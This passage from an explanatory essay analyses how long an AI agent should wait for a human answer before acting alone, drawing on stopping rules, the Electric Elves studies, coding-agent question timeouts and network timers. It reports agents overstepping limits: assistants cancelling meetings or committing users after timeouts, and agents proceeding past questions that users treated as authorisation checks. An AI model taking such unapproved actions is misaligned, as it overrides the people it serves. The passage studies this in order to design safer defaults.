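Waiting 1.5 hours saves $414 on average compared with falling back at once. The exact time hardly matters, since any stopping time between 50 minutes and six hours keeps the expected cost below $190. Stopping much too early is more expensive than stopping much too late. Stopping after ten minutes costs $152 more than the best choice, while stopping after ten hours costs $9 more.

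The curve is this flat partly because of the example's figures. After 1.5 hours, nearly all the quick requests have been answered. The rest started out as 25 slow requests for every 5 that nobody reads, and the answer rate for that mix is 0.25 · 0.1/0.30, or 0.083 per hour, exactly the break-even rate. For the next few hours, each hour of holding loses only slightly more than it gains.

This also makes the best stopping time very sensitive to the costs. If falling back cost $700, the best time would jump to about 7 hours, and at $1,200 it would be about 19.5 hours. An agent that stuck to 1.5 hours would lose less than $5 on average in the first case, but about $81 in the second. A rough estimate of the fallback cost is therefore good enough, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of two.

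An agent that doesn't know what share of people will never answer can stop waiting early and lose almost nothing, at least with these costs. Stopping after 1.5 hours costs $186 or $187 under all three of the curves compared earlier, which are indistinguishable from two hours of records. Waiting 24 hours costs $186 if everyone eventually answers, $223 if 5% never do, and $322 if 15% never do.

### Infinite average waits

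It may seem that an agent should give up immediately if its expected wait is infinite. The Lomax distribution shows why this is wrong. Its hazard is *k*/(*s* + *t*), which always falls, and setting this equal to *c*/*F* gives

T = kF/c − s

If *kF*/*c* − *s* is negative, the agent should act at once. With *k* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25 hours, the average reply time is infinite, but the agent should still wait. For the migration, *F*/*c* is 12 hours, so the agent should wait 0.5 · 12 − 0.25 = 5.75 hours. Its expected cost is then about $220, compared with $600 for falling back at once.

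The agent doesn't have to wait out the few extremely long delays that make the average wait infinite. Half of the replies arrive within 45 minutes and about 80% within 5.75 hours. If the agent can stop waiting at *T*, its loss on any one request is at most the holding cost up to *T* plus the loss from falling back, however late the answer would have been.

The migration's average wait is infinite as well, and there too holding for a while is much better than not holding at all.

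### When the costs change during the wait

If the holding cost varies, the agent compares its current rate, c(*T*), with *F* · h(*T*). Under the accelerating cost of (25/6)*t*² dollars, the rate is about $8 an hour after one hour and $100 an hour after twelve, and the agent should stop waiting after about 5.4 hours. Accelerating costs produce a definite stopping time even when the hazard is constant, because the rate eventually exceeds *F* · h(*T*).

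A late fee that stops growing at $600 after twelve hours has the opposite effect. The hazard still falls to the break-even rate after 1.5 hours, but waiting beyond twelve hours adds nothing to the fee. If the agent never stops waiting, the expected fee is $123, compared with the $186 it would pay on average by falling back after 1.5 hours. This assumes that nobody minds if the migration stays half done forever, which is probably false.

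The cost of falling back can grow too, as it would with a live database. If it grows at a rate *g*, then each hour of holding costs *c* + *g*, and the agent should stop when the hazard falls to (*c* + *g*)/*F*. If the fallback cost in the migration grew by $20 an hour, the agent should stop earlier, after about one hour.

### The Electric Elves model

Scerri and colleagues had to make this comparison for a real office after an early version of Electric Elves, which used a fixed five-minute limit, made some bad decisions. Each user had a software assistant called Friday, whose regular tasks included telling the other people at a meeting whether its user would arrive on time. Friday could ask the user, decide by itself or postpone the meeting, and meanwhile the others might be sitting in the room.

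The model values a decision by its expected quality, which takes into account both how likely it is to be right and how costly a mistake would be. Let *U* be the quality of the user's decision, *A* that of the agent's own decision, p(*t*) the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and W(*t*) the total cost of having waited until then. The expected utility of asking, and then deciding alone at time *T* if no reply has come, is

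EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · (U − W(t)) dt + S(T) · (A − W(T))

The full model lets the quality of both decisions change over time. If both qualities are constant and waiting costs *c* per hour, the formula simplifies to *U* − C(*T*), where *F* = *U* − *A* is the quality lost when the agent decides without the user. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected cost derived above.

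Under Scerri and colleagues' first lemma, the agent should take a decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from leaving it with the user exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If losses from waiting don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant (the constant-hazard case), that point never comes for an agent that was right to ask, so it should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. The lemma doesn't give a stopping time. In the migration, the expected loss from holding forever is infinite, so the agent must stop eventually, but it needs the hazard rate to work out when.

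The researchers estimated that their users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on an office computer, an hour to answer a message on a Palm handheld, and about two days to decide whether to give a research talk. For each, they assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of an answer in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. Given the migration's costs, the agent should wait until it gets an answer if the average is five minutes or an hour, and fall back at once if it is two days.

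For meetings, though, they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so asking and waiting indefinitely scored very badly. For a small meeting with the user in the office, it scored −277, while deciding at once scored 14.8 and asking before deciding scored 41.9. With the user away from the department, waiting indefinitely scored about −60 million. Such scores mostly reflect the assumed exponential growth, and a real meeting would break up long before the penalty grew that large. For a large meeting with the user away, asking before deciding scored 14.6, no better than deciding at once, because a reply was unlikely to come in time.

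Postponing the meeting gives the user more time to reply. In the model, it lowers the penalty for waiting to its level at an earlier time but adds a fixed penalty, so it is worthwhile if the expected reduction is greater than the fixed penalty. The reduction was largest when the chance of a reply was moderate, because a user who is unlikely to reply probably won't use the extra time and one who replies quickly doesn't need it. Asking, postponing and then deciding beat asking and then deciding in only one of the six situations the researchers compared, by 0.15 points. The assistants in daily use often postponed meetings anyway, partly because they could learn more about the user's plans in the meantime, which the simple model does not include.

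Postponing in this way helps only if each hour of waiting costs more than the one before. At a constant $50 an hour, a postponement saves nothing. Repeated postponements also tend to become less useful, since people find each one more annoying and the first has already slowed the growth of the waiting cost.

Scerri and colleagues also tested random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. When the harm from waiting grew slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to whoever would make it best and leave it there. If the harm grew quickly, it was usually better to give that person a brief chance to decide and then take the decision back. At rates in between, the best plans varied much more and often involved passing the decision around several times.

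The penalty for waiting also affected whether Friday asked the user. The researchers counted the situations in which its planning software would ask, and found the most when the penalty was intermediate. Friday decided alone when the penalty was low, because its mistakes then did little harm, and it couldn't risk a slow reply when the penalty was very high. The number of questions also fell as the average reply time rose, fairly suddenly at a point that depended on the penalty for interrupting the user.

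If the stakes and reply times hardly vary from one decision to the next, a simple program is enough. Electric Elves also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop accepting bids. Scerri and colleagues replaced the general planning software for this task with three lines of code that asked and then acted at a calculated time. In three past auctions, the planner had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left. The three lines would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

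An agent facing a hard deadline needs to time its decision more precisely. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) criticised earlier planners for dividing time into steps, because coarse steps can miss the right moment and very fine ones make the calculation too slow. They treated time as continuous in a simulated disaster, where a team had to send fire engines to buildings before the fires spread. The person made better decisions on average but took about three seconds, compared with about half a second for the software agents. The best policy left a decision with the person if more than 3.6 seconds remained and otherwise gave it to the agents. When waiting does no harm until a deadline, an agent can wait until it has only just enough time left to act by itself.

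### Callers who hang up

Someone on hold with a call centre has a similar problem, because they must decide how long to wait without seeing the queue. *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) gives each caller a value *r* for being served and a cost *c* per minute of waiting. It derives the same rule: a caller should hang up when the hazard rate of being served falls to *c*/*r*.

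But in the standard model of a call centre, the hazard never falls. Calls arrive at random, their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and operators take them in order. For a caller who has to wait, the hazard is constant if nobody hangs up and rises if others do. Rational callers should therefore either hang up as soon as they hear that they must wait, or stay on the line until someone answers.

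Real callers don't behave like this. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers hung up when they had to wait 15 seconds and 69% when they had to wait 30. To explain this, they added to the model a small chance that the system has lost the call without the caller knowing, so that no operator will ever answer. The hazard then eventually falls, and it becomes rational to hang up after a while. Callers in Stockholm had faced a similar problem decades earlier, when those who misdialled often heard no ringing tone and could have waited forever.

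Lost calls correspond to the never-answer share, and even a tiny share changes the best policy. Suppose a person answers at a constant rate of one request per hour. If every request gets an answer, an agent with the migration's costs should hold for as long as it takes. If a share *p* of requests goes to dead addresses, it should stop after

T = ln(11 · (1 − p)/p) hours

This is about 5.3 hours if *p* is 5% and only 9.3 hours if *p* is 0.1%. An agent should therefore have a stopping time unless it is practically certain that an answer will come, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of *p* to choose a reasonable one.

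If the hazard rises and then falls, as it does for some log-normal reply times, it may cross *c*/*r* twice. Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that leaving at the first crossing is worse than leaving slightly earlier or later. The best choice is either to leave at once or to wait until the second crossing, and the caller has to compare the two.

They also show that a caller can decide once, at the start, how long to wait. Reconsidering at every moment leads to the same stopping time, as long as the costs stay the same and the caller updates the forecast correctly. An agent can likewise calculate *T* when it sends its question. It needs to recalculate only if it learns something beyond the lack of an answer, such as that the person is on vacation.

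Callers' decisions affect each other. If more callers are willing to wait, the queue gets longer and waiting becomes less worthwhile. Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove that there is exactly one pattern of behaviour in which every caller's choice is best given the resulting waits. Agents asking the same data owner would affect each other in the same way. If they all withdrew their questions sooner, the owner would reach the remaining questions faster, and each agent's estimate of the survival function would no longer be right.

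### How long people persist

People can learn when to stop waiting from a few minutes of experience. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. Each participant played for ten minutes. In each round, they could earn 15 cents by waiting an unknown time for a light to go out, or take 1 cent at any point and start a new round. Rounds were two seconds apart.

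Half of the participants had delays spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds. The other half had heavy-tailed delays, of which a quarter were under 0.8 seconds and half under 3.6 seconds, but a quarter lasted between 15.9 and 90 seconds. Nobody told the participants which delays to expect.

The stopping rule implies opposite policies for the two groups. A good player can earn about 1.9 cents a second by starting new rounds, so that is the holding cost, and quitting means giving up 14 cents. The break-even hazard is therefore 1.9/14, or about 0.14 per second. With heavy-tailed delays, the hazard falls to this level after about two seconds, so the best policy is to quit then. With evenly spread delays, the hazard starts lower, at 0.083, but keeps rising, and the best policy is never to quit. Someone who has waited eight seconds is certain to be paid within the next four.

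Participants learned much of this. McGuire and Kable measured how long each person was willing to wait, up to 11 seconds. The median was 9.73 seconds with evenly spread delays and 3.34 seconds with heavy-tailed ones, and the groups began to differ within about the first minute. Participants with evenly spread delays earned a median of $10.69, close to the $11.25 that a perfectly patient player could expect. A similar amount was possible with heavy-tailed delays, but the median was only $7.29. Several people in that group stayed very patient throughout, and others took the 1 cent straight away, which was a mistake under either kind of delay.

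Starting to wait and then giving up was the best strategy here, because the wait itself gave participants new information. McGuire and Kable point out that this behavior often looks like weak self-control. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* also tested the two kinds of delay and found that people adjust. At any given moment, they were about three times as likely to quit when the delays were heavy-tailed.

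Some evidence also suggests that people tend to wait too long once they have started. In *When to quit*, a study of persistence in depression, the best policy was to give up after three seconds, but participants who didn't quit immediately stayed about two to three seconds longer than that on average. Participants with depression generally overstayed more than the comparison group, so this average may not hold for people in general. Overstaying in these games uses up time for new rounds, so it matters more than in the migration, where even ten hours of holding adds only $9 to the expected cost.

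## Why does one fixed timeout fail?

An agent with a timeout stops waiting after a preset time and does something else. The best time to stop depends heavily on facts that change from one question to the next, so a timeout that works well for one question can fail for another. In the original migration, the best time is about 1.5 hours. A programmer might round this to one hour and use it for every question the agent asks. For the original migration, that would raise the expected cost only from $186 to $187.

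### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose every request eventually gets an answer, 70% quickly and 30% slowly. The hazard rate then never falls below 0.1 per hour, which is above the break-even rate of 0.083, so the agent should hold until the answer comes. If instead the owner is away and replies take 60 hours on average with a constant hazard rate, that rate is only 0.017 per hour, so the agent should restore the old database at once. The holding cost matters too. If holding cost $5 an hour instead of $50, the agent should wait about 40 hours.

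Each row below changes one fact about the migration and gives the expected cost of the best plan and of three plans that wait for a fixed timeout and then fall back.

| Change to the example | Best plan | Best plan's cost | 1-minute timeout | 1-hour timeout | 24-hour timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop after 1.5 hours | $186 | $561 | $187 | $223 |
| Everyone eventually answers | Hold until answered | $156 | $561 | $184 | $159 |
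| Owner away, 60-hour average | Fall back at once | $600 | $601 | $640 | $1,391 |
| Holding costs $5 an hour | Stop after 40 hours | $56 | $560 | $169 | $62 |

The one-hour timeout costs $28 more than the best plan when everyone answers and $40 more when the owner is away. Those are modest losses for a rule that doesn't depend on either condition. But when holding is cheap, the timeout costs three times as much as the best plan, because the agent pays $600 to avoid a wait that would have cost very little.

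The best stopping time can also change a lot with little effect on the cost. If 1% of requests never got an answer instead of 5%, and the other 4% were answered slowly, the best stopping time would rise from 1.5 hours to about 17.6 hours. Stopping after one hour would still cost only $14 more than stopping at the new best time.

The fallback limits these errors. An agent that waits an hour and then restores the old database can't lose more than $650 on any request, however badly its programmer guessed the reply times.

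### What the agent does when time runs out

If the agent deletes the records after an hour of silence instead of falling back, its average cost is $131, lower than $187. But about one request in 180 ends in the unrecoverable $20,000 loss. Whether the lower average justifies that risk is a separate question, and the average itself depends on the chance of harm being 2%. Above 3%, deleting costs more on average than falling back. At 20%, deleting after an hour would cost an average of $1,132.

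Choosing the wrong fallback action at the timeout can cost $945 in that case. Setting the timeout to 24 hours instead of one, with the same fallback, costs $36. It is therefore probably a mistake for a programmer to spend far more time tuning the timeout's length than choosing the fallback action.

### The Electric Elves failures

The office assistants in Electric Elves had problems both without a timeout and with one. At first, each user's assistant, called Friday, learned from the user's past choices which decisions to make itself and which to hand over to the user. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Scerri and colleagues describe people arriving at a meeting and waiting for a absent colleague's assistant to send word, which it never did.

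The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped, but when the system ran around the clock, the limit caused new mistakes. David Pynadath's assistant ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Milind Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. (It also wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director, but that came from a badly learned rule and not from the timeout.)

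Friday had asked because it had learned to leave such decisions to the user, and five minutes without a reply didn't improve its judgement. Scerri and colleagues thought that in both timeout cases it should have taken a less disruptive action, such as delaying the meeting to give the user longer to respond.

Delaying can also go wrong. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and no single postponement did much harm, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other attendees.

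### Sixty seconds in Claude Code

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of its coding agent, Claude Code. If the user didn't answer one of the agent's multiple-choice questions within 60 seconds, the program now told the model to proceed on its best judgement. The release notes list more than thirty changes but don't mention this one.

A user filed a complaint within hours, and it drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments, according to Alders's *Claude Code* (2026). Alders had Claude Code do most of the research into its own history, and advises readers to check any detail they rely on. But the release notes confirm that in version 2.1.200, released on 3 July, Anthropic made questions wait for an answer again unless the user chooses a time limit.

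Thariq, the developer who made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had told the team questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that he had added the timer to try to fix this. Colleagues who tried it had liked it. Thariq apologised and agreed that the timer should have been optional and mentioned in the release notes.

Several people in the same discussion, including Alders, had left an agent to work for hours and come back to find it stuck on an early question. One commenter thought the new default was right because the models were good enough to pick an option and the user could correct them afterwards.

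Many users objected that Anthropic had switched the timer on for everyone without announcing it. Others complained that it gave them too little time to answer. Alders asked whether users were supposed to carry their laptops into the kitchen while making a sandwich, and what would happen if two agents asked for input in the same minute. While another user was looking up the answer in documentation on a second monitor, the agent moved on. One user wrote in *make claude code wait for your answer again* that they had taken longer than 60 seconds to choose lunch.

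Reply times measured elsewhere support them. Developers in the TraceLab data took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and a question that needs thought should take longer to answer. In the migration, 93% of requests are still unanswered after a minute, so an agent with this timer would nearly always delete the records without hearing from the owner.

The timer did not apply to permission prompts, in which Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), which summarises Alders' analysis, reports that both these prompts and plan approvals were exempt, so its headline is misleading. Anthropic's documentation of the later setting also covers only question dialogs.

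But the exemption didn't protect teams that switch permission prompts off, or approve deployment commands in advance, so that the agent can work unattended. For them, a question about whether to use the test system or the live one may be the last check before the agent acts. Thariq hadn't built the question tool as a safety gate, but recognised that some users had come to treat it as one.

According to nocode.tech, the dialog showed a countdown only in the last 20 seconds, and if a user had answered part of a question, the program submitted the incomplete answer. In the optional version, the user can choose a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which the agent continues with whatever options the user has already selected. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, warns that the user might have settled on different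 options, and recommends no timeout for tasks that involve important decisions.

*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes a 60-second timer in OpenAI's Codex at the end of July, similar to Anthropic's.

### When a timeout looks like an answer

The code editor Cursor had a different fault. Its agent sometimes asked as many as ten questions at once, and a timer could run out while the user was still answering. Cursor then sent the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". In the forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a member of Cursor's staff confirmed that the model couldn't distinguish a timeout from a deliberate skip, and that users couldn't change the limit or turn it off.

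Someone who reads a question and deliberately skips it probably doesn't mind which option the agent takes. Someone who is still typing an answer does mind, and someone who has gone to lunch hasn't expressed a preference. A timeout shows only that no answer arrived within the limit, but Cursor was treating it as an answer. Users in the thread asked for a separate message saying that nobody had responded, which would at least let the agent stop or choose a safer option.

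In June 2026, another user reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that the timer also erased half-typed answers. The panel stayed open afterwards, but submitting an answer had no effect. Staff replied that recent versions no longer had the timer. The user then tested three cases (no response, a half-typed answer, and an option selected but not submitted), and all three still timed out.

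By August, Cursor's agent paused until the user answered or skipped the question. A user soon reported this as a fault, in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*. With the timeout removed, an unanswered question could again stall a run indefinitely, which timeouts are meant to prevent.

### Silence as refusal

A program can also treat silence as a "no". In *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, El Bruno (2026) built an example with Microsoft's Agent Framework in which a user tells an agent to buy ten shares in a simulated trade that requires approval. The user has five seconds to type yes or no. If the user types nothing, or something else, the program prompts again, up to five times, and then refuses the trade. The refusal lasts for the rest of that request, so the model can't keep requesting approval.

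The program makes this decision by fixed rules, without input from the model, so its behaviour is easy to test. El Bruno chose such short limits for a live demonstration and recommends that real applications match them to the risk of the action. In the migration, 97% of requests would still be open after 25 seconds, so the program would refuse nearly every deletion, including the many that the owner was about to approve.

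Treating silence as refusal prevents unauthorised actions, but it is safe only when doing nothing is safe. The checkout service that was leaking memory needed a restart, and an automatic refusal would have left it leaking. A refusal also doesn't settle what the agent should do next. If nobody approves the deletion, the migration is still half done, and the agent must either keep holding or fall back.

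### The case for a fixed limit

Fixed timeouts are common for good reasons. A person who knows that the agent waits an hour can plan around it. An auditor can compare two timestamps to check whether the agent followed the rule, which is much harder if the limit came from a forecast that the agent has since updated. A fixed timeout also makes it easy to explain to the owner why the agent restored the old database at ten o'clock.

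A fixed limit also needs no reply-time data. An agent that has asked someone only three questions can't reliably estimate a hazard rate, and a limit calculated from a poor estimate may be worse than a sensible round number. In the original migration, the loss curve is flat, so a rough guess does almost as well as the best limit.

These advantages depend on people knowing about the limit. Claude Code had a fixed limit of 60 seconds, but users couldn't plan around it because Anthropic hadn't announced it and the countdown stayed hidden for the first 40 seconds.

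### Alternatives to a single number

A timeout can depend on the situation and still be simple. For the migration, the agent could fall back at once if the owner is away, wait 24 hours if holding costs less than $10 an hour, and otherwise wait one hour. In every row of the table above, this rule costs at most $28 more than the best plan, while the one-hour timeout costs up to $113 more. An auditor can still check the rule by hand. Computer networks continually adjust their timeouts to the delays they measure, but an agent rarely has that many replies to learn from.

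It also matters whether anyone is there to answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that run agents, separates work that a person is watching from unattended work. Under one of its rules, work counts as watched only if it began with a message that the person typed. This would keep a scheduled overnight job from waiting for someone to reply. A typed message is weaker evidence that someone is watching an hour into a long task, when the person may have gone home.

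When a timeout ends, the agent can also decide again instead of automatically taking one particular action. Suppose that after an hour the agent checks the owner's calendar and sees a meeting that ends in two hours. If the owner replies within ten minutes of the meeting's end, waiting costs about $108 more, far less than the $600 cost of falling back. If the calendar shows a vacation until Monday, the agent should fall back immediately. Deciding again is worthwhile only if the agent looks at something new.

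It also has to count the extensions it has already made. Each five-minute extension would cost the migration only about $4, but fifty would cost $208, and an agent that considered them one at a time might never notice the total. After one meeting was moved almost 50 times, Scerri and colleagues had Friday plan the whole sequence in advance. Friday could then ask, make one large postponement if necessary, and ask again before deciding.

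Finally, different kinds of request can have different defaults. A commenter in the discussion that Thariq joined pointed out that Claude Code's question tool covers authorisation, missing information and preferences, and argued that these shouldn't share a timeout. If the user doesn't say which colour a button should be, the agent can pick one after a few minutes and mention it later. If it lacks a fact, it may need to wait or work on something else. If it lacks authorisation, it shouldn't treat silence as permission.

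Some programs make part of this distinction. OpenClaw, another agent program, gives questions their own timeout and gives approvals a ten-minute window that the model can't override. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude also separates permission requests from clarifying questions, although by default either can stay open indefinitely. Electric Elves later let its users forbid particular actions, even if the assistant calculated that they were best.

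The form of a request doesn't reliably show which kind it is. The migration agent could ask "Are these records duplicates?", which looks like a request for a fact, or "May I delete these records?", which is a request for permission. A yes to either question leads to the same deletion, but a program that chose the default by the type of dialog would treat the two differently. The default should therefore depend on what the agent will do with the answer.

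## What can computer networks teach about timeouts and repeated requests?

A computer that sends data over the internet relies on an acknowledgement from the other end to confirm that the data arrived. If none comes, the network may have dropped the data or the acknowledgement, or may just be slow. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s and have far more measurements of it than anyone has of people answering agents. Some of their methods also suit questions to people. Others assume that a second attempt has an independent chance of success, which is often false when both attempts go to the same person.

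### The retransmission timer

Much internet traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which sends data in small packets and resends a packet if its acknowledgement is late. Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, set out the standard rule for deciding what counts as late, also known as RFC 6298. The sender keeps a running average of the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. It also keeps a running average of how far the measurements stray from that, called the variation. Then

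timeout = average + 4 · variation

The first measurement becomes the average, and half of it becomes the variation. After each later measurement, the sender updates both:

new variation = 3/4 · old variation + 1/4 · (gap between the measurement and the old average)

new average = 7/8 · old average + 1/8 · measurement

Suppose the first acknowledgement takes 600 milliseconds. The variation is 300, so the timeout is 1,800 milliseconds. If the next one takes 1,000, the variation rises to 325 and the average to 650, which gives a timeout of 1,950. If the one after that takes exactly 650, the variation falls to 244 and the timeout to 1,625. An unexpected reply time lengthens the timeout, and steady replies shorten it again. The timeout starts at one second, before there are any measurements, and never goes below that.

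Each time the timeout expires, the sender resends the packet and *backs off* by doubling the timeout, so 1.6 seconds becomes 3.3, then 6.5. If acknowledgements are late because the network is congested, resending at a constant rate adds traffic to the queues that caused the delay. Paxson and colleagues write that the internet relies to a considerable degree on correct timers to avoid *congestion collapse*, in which the network is so busy with repeated packets that little new data gets through.

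Resending a packet makes it harder to measure how long an acknowledgement takes. Suppose the sender resends a packet after two seconds and an acknowledgement arrives 0.1 seconds later. It could be for the first copy, after 2.1 seconds, or for the second, after 0.1 seconds. If the sender wrongly assumed it was for the second, it would shorten its timeout and resend even more packets needlessly. *Karn's rule* is to ignore measurements from resent packets unless timestamps show which copy was acknowledged. With this rule alone, a sender whose timeout is too short could keep resending every packet and never get a valid measurement. Doubling the timeout after each resend prevents this, because the longer timeout stays in force until a packet is acknowledged without being resent.

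An agent that sends reminders has the same problem. If it asks a question at nine, sends a reminder at noon and gets an answer at 12:10, recording a reply time of ten minutes would make the person look fast. Here a timestamp can't show whether the reminder prompted the answer, because the person may have been working on the answer since 11:30. If the agent wants to know how long people take without a reminder, it should treat the question as censored at noon.

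The timer's formula adapts to measured delays but ignores the consequences of waiting or acting. In the migration example, answers take 2.75 hours on average, and their times differ from that average by a mean of 4 hours, so the formula would give a timeout of almost 19 hours. Only 4% of answers take longer than that, so it is a sensible point at which to call an answer unusually late, but the agent should have restored the old database after 1.5 hours. The timeout would also be unstable, because the running averages mostly reflect the last dozen or so replies. After a long run of quick replies, it would fall to about 40 minutes.

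### Degrees of suspicion

A timer only distinguishes between late and not late. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a method that reports a growing level of suspicion instead. One computer sends another a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The receiver records the gaps between heartbeats and uses them to estimate *P*, the probability that a gap would last longer than the current silence. The level of suspicion is

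φ = −log₁₀ *P*

So φ is 1 if only 10% of gaps last this long, 2 if only 1% do, and 3 if only 0.1% do.

Several programs can use the same φ and react at different levels. In Hayashibara and colleagues' example, a master computer hands out jobs to workers. When φ for a silent worker reaches a low threshold, the master stops sending it new jobs. At a moderate threshold it gives the unfinished jobs to other workers, and at a high one it removes the silent worker from its list. The migration agent could likewise stop sending the data owner further questions after half an hour, restore the old database after 1.5 hours, and look for a new contact after two days. These actions cause different amounts of disruption, so there is no reason to give them the same timeout.

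The researchers tested their detector by sending about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. Of nearly 6 million heartbeats, 0.4% never arrived, including 1,093 in a row over about two minutes. Neither computer failed, so the detector was wrong every time it suspected a failure. At the same speed of detection, it made mistakes about as often as one of the two older methods they compared it with, and did better than the other.

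But φ was a poor guide to the actual probabilities. The detector assumes that gaps follow a bell curve, under which very long gaps almost never happen. A φ of 8 should mean one chance in 100 million, yet single lost heartbeats pushed φ that high often enough that raising the threshold from 8 to 12 significantly reduced the mistake rate. People's reply times are much more skewed than a bell curve, so an agent using this method would have to calculate *P* from a measured survival function. *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a documentation page for Hazelcast software, which runs across several computers, explains that the detector needs a longer silence to reach the same level of suspicion if the network becomes slow or unreliable.

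φ also doesn't measure how likely it is that the other side has failed. After ten hours of silence in the migration, φ is about 1 because only about 10% of the answers that will ever come are still outstanding. But the chance of an answer is still 65%, not 10%, because few requests go to a dead address in the first place. If the agent reports one number to the people waiting for the migration, it should be the 65%.

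### Sending a second copy

A web search may need results from 100 servers, and it isn't complete until the slowest one responds. If each server takes more than a second one time in 100, about 63% of these searches (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will take more than a second.

When a request is slow, a program can send a second copy, called a *hedged request*, to another server with the same data. The program uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other copy. If delays on different servers are independent, both copies take more than a second only about one time in 10,000, and only about 1% of searches are slow.

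Sending every request twice would double the load, so systems usually send a second copy only when the first has taken longer than 95% of requests normally do. This adds about 5% to the load. In a Google benchmark, each run read 1,000 values spread across 100 servers. Without second copies, the slowest 0.1% of runs took at least 1,800 milliseconds. Sending a second copy of any request still unanswered after 10 milliseconds cut that figure to 74 milliseconds, with only 2% more requests.

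Google also tested *tied requests*, in which two copies of a request join different servers' queues at nearly the same time, each carrying the address of the other server. When one server starts work, it signals the other to drop its copy. On an otherwise quiet system, this cut the median response time by 16% and the time for the slowest one in a thousand requests by 38%, while increasing disk use by less than 1%.

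Hedging, which means sending the same request to a second server, works when the first server causes the delay, perhaps because it is busy with another job. It doesn't help if the request itself is difficult, or if whatever slows down the first server also slows down the second.

The 95% rule works badly for requests to people. In the migration, 5% of requests never get an answer, so the share answered never reaches 95%. Among requests that do get an answer, it takes 16.6 hours for 95% of the answers to arrive. By then the agent has lost $830, more than the $600 that falling back would have cost. Server engineers choose a high percentile to limit the extra load. An agent has to weigh the second person's time against the cost of holding, and at $50 an hour it may need to ask that person much sooner.

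Servers that hold the same data normally give the same answer, but people may disagree. One employee might call the records duplicates, and another might know they belong to separate customers. If the agent acts on the first reply and cancels the other request, it won't learn about the disagreement. It will also tend to act on the reply of whoever spent less time checking.

### When starting again helps

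A program can also abandon a slow attempt and start again, as people do when they reload a web page that hangs. Wolter and Reinecke (2010), in *Stochastic Models for Dependable Services*, compare the average time of a fresh attempt with the average time the current one still needs. With the cost of retrying included, measured in time, starting again helps when

expected remaining wait > expected wait of a fresh attempt + cost of retrying

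Suppose nine downloads in ten take one second and the tenth takes 91 seconds. The average is ten seconds. A download that has run for slightly more than one second needs almost 90 more, so the program should start again. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, give the average total time as

average time spent on each attempt / chance that an attempt finishes before the restart

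If the program restarts any download that takes longer than a second, each attempt takes one second and has a 90% chance of finishing. The download then takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, seconds in total, compared with ten seconds without restarts. But if the program restarts after half a second, no download ever finishes.

Whether restarts can help depends on the *relative variation*, which is the standard deviation of the completion time divided by its average. It is exactly 1 for an exponential distribution, where a fresh attempt has the same prospects as an old one and restarting changes nothing. If it is above 1, some restarts shorten the average. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain why with a bus stop. Someone who arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, simply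 because long gaps take up more of the day. If *m* is the average gap and *v* its relative variation, the average wait for the next bus is

(*m*/2) · (1 + *v*²)

This is longer than *m* whenever *v* is above 1. An attempt interrupted at a random moment is likewise probably one of the long ones, so replacing it with a fresh attempt saves time on average. If each restart causes a delay *d*, occasional restarts at random moments help when

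*v*² > 1 + 2*d*/*m*

For the downloads, *v* is 2.7 and the average remaining time at a random moment is about 41 seconds, so such restarts are worthwhile if each one adds less than 31 seconds of overhead.

Restarts can still help when the relative variation is below 1, if their timing is well chosen. *Mean-performance of Sharp Restart II* (2021) shows that some fixed restart times are harmful if the relative variation is below 1, and some are helpful if it is above 1. Pal and Reuveni prove that the best fixed time is at least as good as any random schedule. The average completion time under a random schedule is a weighted average of those for fixed times, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

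To choose the best time, the program needs to know how long attempts usually take. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule for programs that don't know this. It runs successive attempts for 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, and so on in the same pattern. Those 15 attempts divide the time equally among the four lengths, with eight units for each. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies restarts to programs that plan a robot's path by random search. It explains that if the best possible schedule takes *L* units on average, the 1993 schedule takes at most a constant multiple of *L* · log *L*, and no other schedule can guarantee a better rate of growth.

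### Reminders to the same person

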